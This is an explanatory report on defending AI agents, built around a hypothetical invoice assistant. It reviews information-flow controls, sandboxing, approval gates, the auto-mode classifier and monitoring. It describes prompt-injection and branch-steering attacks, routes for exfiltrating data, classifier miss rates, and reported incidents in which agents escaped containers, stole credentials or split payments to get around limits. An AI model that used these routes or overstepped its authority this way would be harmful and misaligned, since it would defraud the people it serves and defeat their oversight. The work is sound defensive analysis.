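Suppose, for example, that the bookkeeper and the owner may read the ledger, and the bookkeeper and a supplier may read that supplier's emails. Only the bookkeeper may read a reply that draws on both, so the harness won't send it to the supplier.

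The labels support two basic policies. The harness allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced it. It lets the agent send data only if every recipient is on that data's list of permitted readers. Costa and colleagues note that the second policy doesn't prevent an injection by itself, but it limits what a hijacked agent can reveal.

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any results arrive, whereas the planner in FIDES works step by step and can open a variable if it needs the contents. Opening an untrusted variable makes the whole context untrusted, and the harness then blocks consequential actions for the rest of the run. The planner can often avoid opening the variable by asking the reader a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into a yes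 or no.

The policies matter as much as the separation. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 21 attacks succeeded with the policies off, because the planner sometimes opened untrusted variables and carried on. None succeeded with the policies on. The test used one fixed style of attack, so it would be weak evidence for a trained defence, but the policies don't depend on how an attack is worded.

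FIDES reduced task completion most on the banking tasks, which resemble the invoice assistant's. It completed 52.5% of them, compared with 98.8% for an unprotected agent. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocks the transfer once the agent has read the file. The benchmark's policies were also looser than the firm would need, because they did not check the details of each call. Under those policies, a reader could still supply a false account number if the planner had never opened the email. FIDES can check individual details, but a stricter rule would probably block more tasks.

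*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a successor built on FIDES. The FIDES planner doesn't receive the policies, so it can make the context untrusted unnecessarily and have its next action blocked. PRUDENTIA's planner receives the policies and labels, and must justify opening a variable before it opens it.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action. This would be risky for the invoice assistant, because a bookkeeper who vouched for the supplier's email would also be vouching for the paragraph about new bank details.

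With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without human help, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. Across all the tasks each system completed, PRUDENTIA needed human help 7.3 times on average and FIDES 41.3 times. The table lists these results with the earlier ones, with averages weighted by the number of tasks.

| Design | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without a person | Reported by |
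|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 152 | 82% | Costa and colleagues |
| Planner with hidden results and no reader | GPT-4o | 0 | 46% | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 0 | 52% | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not measured | 51% | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-5 | 0 by design | 57% | Kolluri and colleagues |
| PRUDENTIA | GPT-5 | 0 by design | 73% | Kolluri and colleagues |

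The zeros for GPT-5 depend partly on the assumption that a person rejects every harmful call the policies pass on to them. The models also differ, so the CaMeL row doesn't show that CaMeL is worse than PRUDENTIA. But the two GPT-5 rows are a fair comparison, and they suggest that better planning can recover much of the usefulness lost to strict rules.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA in a web browser, where the agent had to comment on or upvote posts. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack without human intervention, while between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted an ordinary agent, depending on the model and website. These tasks suit the design unusually well, since an agent can upvote a post without reading it.

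With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA's extra planning raised the cost of a banking task to about 3.9 US cents, from 0.4 cents for a basic agent that used the same labels. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost, and it hardly matters for a firm that processes a few hundred invoices a month.

### What still gets through

Labels can guarantee that the values a system treats as trusted stay the same however an attacker changes the untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves this for a small programming language that can express designs like CaMeL. The guarantee doesn't cover untrusted values, so an attacker who can't redirect a payment could still give a false due date, or make the model that reads an urgent email return an empty summary.

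The guarantee also fails if the software tracks the data incorrectly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss that a value depends on a condition. Suppose a program marks an invoice as "not urgent", then changes the mark if the email mentions a deadline. If the email mentions no deadline, the mark stays "not urgent" and keeps its trusted label, even though it now depends on the email's contents.

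Policies are another weak point because somebody has to write and update them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that relies on ordinary users to do this. Firms may also mistake a sentence in the agent's instructions for an enforced policy. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

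An attacker can also exploit the branches a planner writes to handle different cases. For example, the planner might write a program that normally pays the invoice but updates the supplier list if the email announces new bank details. Because the program already allows this update, an attacker can trigger a harmful one with an ordinary sentence about a new account, without a hidden instruction.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) tested this on 101 tasks with agents that operate websites and graphical interfaces. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against agents with a plain dual-LLM design, so the separation hardly helped. Such agents are especially exposed because the planner typically needs a separate fallback for each screen state it expects (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026).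 Zingrillo and colleagues propose fixing in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. For the invoice assistant, the branch for new bank details could be limited to sending the bookkeeper a note.

Some tasks can't be planned until a model has read untrusted text. For example, the steps for registering as a new customer's supplier may appear only in a letter from that customer. The harness can refuse the task, ask a person, or let the planner read the letter and lose the guarantee that untrusted text can't influence the plan.

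CaMeL and FIDES also trust the user, the planner and the tools. If a currency conversion tool had a malicious description, that description would reach the planner directly, without a label marking it as untrusted. Labels also don't stop an agent that drifts from its task. If the assistant splits a £9,000 payment in two to get around its limit, the labels allow both payments because each goes to a checked account at the bookkeeper's request.

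### Sandboxes and limits on outbound access

Data-flow rules apply to tool calls that pass through the harness. A coding agent also starts programs, which can open files and network connections directly. A sandbox can restrict these programs too. The operating system can block access to files outside a chosen folder, and a network gateway can block connections to any address that isn't on an approved list.

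Outbound limits have to be broad, because almost any connection can carry data. Willison points out that an agent can leak information by loading an image or by giving the user a link to click. The web address contains the information, so the attacker's server receives it with the request. Meta therefore recommends that an agent visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, never addresses it has composed itself. It also suggests running a research agent's browser without the user's saved logins, so there is less to steal.

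A list of permitted websites works poorly when attackers can use the same websites. Willison describes a flaw in GitHub's official tool server. An attacker could post a public issue containing instructions, and an agent that read it could copy material from a private repository into a public proposal for a code change. The connection never leaves GitHub, so a gateway that permits GitHub can't stop the leak. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents similarly used a permitted package service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

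The invoice assistant needs only its mail service, file store and bank, and a gateway can block everything else. But a hijacked assistant could still send data to anyone by email, or to a payee in the reference line of a bank payment. The firm therefore also has to check the recipient of each message and payment. A list of suppliers' known email addresses would cover most replies, and the harness could hold the rest for the bookkeeper to review.

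### Safe decisions that combine into a leak

Software projects often run automated pipelines when somebody reports a bug or proposes a change, and some of these pipelines now include a coding agent. On a public project, a stranger can write the text that the agent reads. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports what Elad Meged of Novee Security found by testing agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories.

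In Anthropic's pipeline, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the command's output by default. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they could put a secret on a public page. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, an attacker could have stolen credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic patched the pipeline several times, and after each patch Meged found another route. In the final round, he recovered secrets without connecting to an attacker's server, writing a file or creating a log entry, so a gateway that blocks unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped him.

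Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex had related faults. When Gemini CLI ran a command, it failed to enforce a restriction that the operator had set. Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Codex protects a list of file locations, but in multi-stage pipelines, a later stage could trust material that an earlier one had left in a shared workspace.

Novee builds AI agents for security testing, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. But Anthropic paid Meged for his reports and Google published its own advisory, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. The companies also shipped similar default settings to customers, so other organisations could have had the same problem.

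Siu and colleagues explain that individually safe actions can add up to a violation. Meged's remedy is to check again when a later stage uses the data, instead of relying on an earlier judgement that a command was harmless. FIDES's labels should do this in principle. The output of a command that reads a secret would keep the secret's short list of permitted readers, and the harness would refuse to publish it to everyone. Costa and colleagues did not test FIDES on build pipelines, so nobody knows how many legitimate reports the rule would also block.

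Meged advises teams to trace every place where an agent's output feeds a later stage with different permissions. In the invoice assistant, saving an attachment to the accounts folder and paying a supplier whose account is on the list are each harmless alone. They become dangerous together if a step between them copies bank details from saved attachments into the supplier list, because the payment rule then allows payment to an account number that no person has checked.

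## Human approval before an action

Several of the designs above leave the hardest cases to a person, such as when CaMeL's policy stops a payment to an unchecked account or an agent needs all three of the permissions in Meta's rule. Approval protects the firm only if that person refuses the bad actions. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people do.

### How an approval gate works

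An approval gate is a point where the harness holds an action until a person or another model allows it. Suppose the firm requires approval for changes to suppliers' bank details, and the invoice assistant has just read the fraudulent email:

1. The model outputs a tool call to replace the supplier's account number.
2. The harness compares the call with the firm's rules, which typically list calls to allow, calls to ask about and calls to refuse. This call matches an "ask" rule, so the harness holds it.
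3. The harness shows the bookkeeper a request, which may contain the exact call, a description the model wrote, or both.
4. The bookkeeper allows or refuses the call.
5. If the bookkeeper allows it, the harness executes the call and adds the result to the context. Otherwise it adds the refusal, and the model chooses another step.

The action in step 5 can differ from what the bookkeeper meant to allow in step 4, partly because the text of a command often doesn't show its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched off the prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows whatever that file contains.

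*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command in two workspaces, where it is safe in one and harmful in the other because its effect depends on what the workspace contains.

The data an action depends on can also change after the approval request. If the bookkeeper approves a payment to "supplier 88" and the harness looks up the account number only afterwards, another session could replace the number in between. To prevent this, the harness can store the account and amount with the approval, execute only that exact call, and ask again if anything has changed.

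### Single actions, plans and standing rules

Asking a person to approve each action gives them the most control and the most work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 deployed systems and rated it the most mentally demanding. When people have to approve many mostly harmless actions, they pay less attention, which is called approval fatigue.

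A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command or take another single action. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because they may reject a plan simply to get a different approach. Approving a plan restricts the agent only if the harness checks each later call against it.

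The third option is a standing rule, which decides a whole class of actions in advance. Many Claude Code users have set very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 62% have switched off all permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Some rules are broader than they look. Permission to run any Python script, for example, lets an agent do almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* adds that such permissions tend only to grow, and proposes warning users when their accumulated "always allow" choices have substantially increased the risk.

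Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared standing rules with two other ways of supervising an agent. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

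The group asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, the group with the model 53.9%, and the group with rules only about 40%. The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel protected. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass, but Yan counted approving it as a failure because the task didn't require it. Yan assigned late recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random.

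A rule protects the firm without further human attention only if it determines whether an action is allowed. "Never pay an account that nobody has checked" meets this condition, but under "ask before paying" a busy bookkeeper still has to decide.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether risky actions may go ahead, and the user gets an approval request only in unusual cases. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended the default to every plan.

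Anthropic mainly argued that people hardly review approval requests. Users approve 97% of them, but that is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. To find out what people do with a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor.

The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

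Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same.

The setting probably contributed to the low refusal rate. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report what they earned or whether they gained anything by catching the command. A developer protecting an employer's database might read more carefully, but might also read less carefully without an evaluator watching. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented in the later figure.

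Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic benefits commercially from the conclusion that its software reviews commands better than its customers do. It reports that business customers using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment. Willison, who has often criticised defences that rely on a model's judgement, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's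 claims about prompt injection.

### How the classifier decides and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which actions that only read files go ahead automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that decides whether to allow them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the decision, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly.

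The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about any action the first flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
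|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

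The classifier did much worse on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and the test dates from April. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Apollo's artificial attacks now get past it 7% of the time, down from 12%.

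Anthropic cites a test by another company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effect. The same test gives better evidence that automatic review can help, because OpenAI's auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got through Claude Code's auto mode in three of five runs.

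### Combining a person with a classifier

A firm could require both the classifier and a person to allow each action. If their errors were independent, the chance that a dangerous command got past both would be

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(classifier misses) = 0.864 × 0.110 ≈ 0.095

Anthropic's counts cover 1,053 commands. Testers refused 143 of them, including 6 that the classifier allowed, so both the testers and the classifier stopped 137. The classifier also blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Both missed the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

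| Who reviews the command | Dangerous commands missed, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 910 | 86.4% |
| Classifier alone | 116 | 11.0% |
| Both, if their errors were independent | about 100 | 9.5% |
| Both, from Anthropic's counts | 110 | 10.4% |

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the testers' errors were not independent of the classifier's. A likely explanation is that some dangerous commands are hard for both to recognize. The errors may overlap even more in practice. The testers weren't relying on the classifier, but a bookkeeper who knows that software has already screened a request may read it less carefully.

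The order of review matters too. If the person reviews only the commands that the classifier has blocked, and can overrule it, the 116 commands that the classifier missed would go ahead without human review. If the person approved blocked commands as readily as the testers did, another 800 would go ahead, making 916 in total, slightly more than with no classifier. A warning that the classifier had objected should make people more careful, but Anthropic doesn't rely on this for the most serious cases. For example, a user who wants to send secrets outside the organisation has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

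False alarms determine how many approval requests people receive. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and one of them is dangerous. With both stages, the classifier blocks about four harmless actions and probably the dangerous one. A person who reviews the blocked actions gets about five requests instead of 1,000. With the first stage alone, the person would get about 86, nearly all of them false alarms. A false alarm may only make the agent retry once, but users switch the protection off if there are too many.

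### Other experiments on human reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, and it was a known problem long before language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research in which people monitored reliable machines less closely and became less able to step in when something failed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

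Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people who knew Python. Each used a coding agent for six tasks, and in two of these the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 39% of these defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent nearly 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and less than six on those where they didn't.

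A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task just before it had an obvious error, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Attackers can exploit this trust. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with help from a compromised agent. Only 8.6% of those who received a fixed warning notice later said anything had seemed unusual, compared with 20% of those who received a persistent reminder and 25% of those who received alerts that interrupted the task. The alerts helped most where checking was easy. They raised the share who noticed from 9.8% to 50% with an agent that searched the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% with one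 that handled email.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 183 people with a fixed notice | An agent deceiving them | 8.6% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | A dangerous command among routine ones | 13.6% |
| Li and colleagues | 60 people with interrupting alerts | An agent deceiving them | 25% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A hidden defect in code | 39% |
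| Yan | 34 people approving every action | An action beyond the task | 59.6% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods from the table. Still, Yan's participants did best, and they had only 18 decisions to make, each with a plain description of the action and its recipient or cost. Anthropic's testers had to interpret commands, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check an agent's actions closely before approving them. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The difference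 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

In Anthropic data summarised by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, experienced users approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

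People can oversee an agent better when it asks for approval rarely and at an important moment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people completed some web tasks alone and watched recordings of an agent, OpenAI's Operator, doing others. The websites used manipulative designs such as pre-ticked boxes. When the agent paused for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always checked what it had done. They avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. But they tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and some never noticed the alternatives.

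### When the agent's own account misleads the reviewer

A reviewer often learns what an agent is doing from the agent itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people using Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser. One participant used it to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

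The agent in this example made an honest error, but after an injection, the attacker can influence the description the reviewer sees as well as the action. The invoice assistant might describe the fraudulent edit as "update supplier record to match latest invoice", which is accurate and gives the bookkeeper no reason to object. A long run of harmless requests can also make a reviewer less attentive before the harmful one arrives. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) notes that researchers have studied attacks that flood human reviewers in this way.

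Better explanations don't necessarily make people more accurate at checking an agent's work. When participants in the Microsoft studies wrongly accepted an answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right.

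Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason, but human reviewers often see little besides those explanations. The maintainer who refused malicious code from AISI's test agent in July could read the code itself, so they didn't have to trust the agent's description of it.

### Gates that keep human judgement useful

*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It argues that a reviewer who gets hundreds of requests, unlike one who gets five, will probably approve a malicious action late in the series. The argument is based on modelling, not a study of people, but Anthropic's results suggest the same. A firm should therefore request approval rarely, and only for actions it can't reverse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

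Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough to help people block bad actions. In Yan's experiment, the model cut requests from 18 to 10, but people did not block more of the excessive actions. Each request must also make a bad action easy to recognise.

The invoice assistant might need only three gates: for a change to a supplier's bank details, for the release of a payment, and for an email to an address the firm has never used. Fixed rules in the harness should trigger them. Kolluri and colleagues point out that an attacker can't talk such rules out of asking, and they recommend that each request show where its data came from. For the fraudulent edit, the bookkeeper would see:

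- the old and new account numbers, taken from the supplier list and the pending call;
- the email that supplied the new number, with its sender and date;
- the payments now waiting for that supplier;
- a phone number for the supplier from the original contract, not from the email.

None of this depends on the model's description. The phone number matters most, because calling the supplier gives the bookkeeper evidence that neither the assistant nor a classifier has. It also makes the check easier, which Li and colleagues found to be important.

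*Shall We Approve?* proposes CAPER, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment, runs a shell command there and records its effects. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model finds a mismatch, CAPER restores the snapshot. In one test, CAPER blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that used the same commands as dangerous tasks. A harness could also show the recorded effects to a person. The method doesn't suit payments or emails, because restoring a snapshot can't undo them.

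The reviewer also needs more choices than approve or reject. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting people reject either a single action or the agent's whole approach. Otherwise, an agent refused permission to edit the supplier list may try to enter the new account directly in a payment. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may have been tired.

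A firm can test whether its approval step works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal, and occasionally planting a bad proposal that the system blocks even if somebody approves it. If the bookkeeper approves planted payments to unknown accounts, the assistant is in effect paying suppliers on its own, even if the firm's policy requires human approval. The tests have to be rare, or they will add to reviewers' fatigue.

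### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

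The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If reviewers approve prompts by habit, even a record of human approval for every action would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

The Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so Article 14 probably doesn't apply to the invoice assistant. It would apply if the firm used a similar agent to rank job applicants.

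Under the Act as passed in 2024, the duties for most of the listed high-risk uses start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A firm with a high-risk system should check the current consolidated text of the Act for its start date.

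## Monitoring and stopping a running agent

An approval gate holds only the actions a firm chose in advance. If the invoice assistant does harm through an action that needs no approval, or one the bookkeeper approved by mistake, somebody has to notice and stop it while it is running. The amount of further harm depends on how fast the assistant works and how long people take to notice and stop it.

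### How much an agent does before it stops

The time between a harmful act and a stop has four parts:

- *d*₁, from the harmful act to the alert;
- *d*₂, from the alert until a person looks at it;
- *d*₃, from then until the person decides to stop the agent;
- *d*₄, from the decision until the agent can no longer act.

If the agent takes *r* actions an hour, the number of actions it takes before the stop is roughly

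*N* = *r* × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + *d*₄)

The July attack on Hugging Face gives a real value for *r*. In a summary that Schneier quotes, the company says the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Over those 108 hours, the average was about 163 actions an hour across all the agents. At that rate, the agents could take about 82 more actions during a response that lasts 30 minutes in total, and about 11,700 during one that lasts three days.

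Both response times are plausible. AISI took about three days to notice what its agents were doing, while OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring system also has up to 30 minutes to notify staff before that period begins, so OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour in total. An agent could take 163 actions in that hour, even if the stop then took effect immediately.

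The hourly rate also varied widely around the average. Daily counts from noze work out to 47 actions an hour on 10 July, when the agents were mostly exploring, and 320 an hour on 11 July. A 30-minute delay would have allowed about 24 actions on 10 July and 160 on 11 July.

However, the number of actions doesn't measure harm. The SC Media commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* points out that most of the agents' actions achieved nothing and a handful did nearly all the damage. An agent uploaded the malicious dataset at 04:35 on 11 July. By 04:38 Hugging Face's server had returned its internal settings, and by 05:04 the company's credentials were on the agents' message board. Stopping the agents 30 minutes after the server returned its settings would have been four minutes too late to keep the credentials off the board.

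A slower response could still have helped a great deal. The agents didn't run their first command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07, so staff had more than 11 hours after the leak to block that step by taking the dataset processor offline. The estimate is useful for comparing response times, but a firm also needs to know which single actions would do it the most damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database within nine seconds. No person can respond that fast, so an action like that needs a check before it runs.

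### Getting an alert to someone who understands it

Several security tools produced alerts during the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze, but the alerts weren't given enough priority, so nobody put them together in time. The agents had also compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, so somebody watching the raw traffic would have missed most of it. A simple search of the logs later recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing the agents' encoding.

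People can't read everything, even after the event. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the three outside researchers at OpenAI had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the material. If they had split the 70,000 messages and files equally and worked eight hours a day for their six days there, each would have had about seven seconds per item and no time for the transcripts. Anyone supervising many running agents also has to rely on software, and AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

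Operators can get clearer alerts by planting tripwires, which are items that legitimate work never touches and routine activity is therefore unlikely to trigger. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. The invoice assistant's firm could leave a fake bank token in an unused folder and have the harness raise an alert if anything tries to use it. This tripwire would not detect harm done with the assistant's normal tools, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

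OpenAI's second compromise, on 19 July, shows how much can happen after a good alert. The agents read the stored secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, broke out of a container onto its host machine after nearly four hours, and created an administrator account after four and three quarter hours. Staff began stopping the runs only after five and a half hours. A stop within an hour would have come before all three of the agents' actions. OpenAI's timeline mainly lists what the agents did, so it doesn't show whether the delay came from noticing the alert, understanding it or deciding what to do.

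### How often people interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how people supervise agents day to day. It covers Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers built.

A turn in Claude Code lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approvals far more often. Anthropic interprets these two trends as a shift from checking each step to watching for problems.

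That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures show that people often steer an agent while it works, but not how many harmful actions they saw or whether they stopped them in time.

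Many turns leave little opportunity to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often find that the agent has finished. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in January, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Humans were also less involved in harder tasks. Among the customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the sampled calls, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Stopping the agent after one of these calls would not have undone it.

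Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of its stops it asked for approval before acting, and in 12% it lacked credentials or other access. These stops help because the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. But a hijacked agent can't be relied on to ask, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

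Claude itself classified the data, and Anthropic could not always tell whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. The figures also predate the change that made auto mode the default and removed many of the prompts that had kept users at the screen.

### Five ways to stop an agent

The bookkeeper could type "stop" to the assistant, press a stop button in the harness, end the program on the computer where it runs, cut the assistant's network connection or revoke its tokens. Each method depends on something different and can leave part of the work running.

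| Means | What it depends on | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | The model reads it and obeys | Everything, if the model carries on |
| Interrupt in the harness | The harness controls every tool | Requests already sent, programs the agent started, sub-agents with their own harness |
| Ending the process | Somebody can reach the machine | Scheduled jobs, agents on other machines, queued actions |
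| Cutting the network | The cut covers every route out | Changes to local files, requests that outside services have accepted |
| Revoking credentials | The firm knows every credential, and services check for revocation | Queued actions, credentials nobody has listed, access through a login that is still open |

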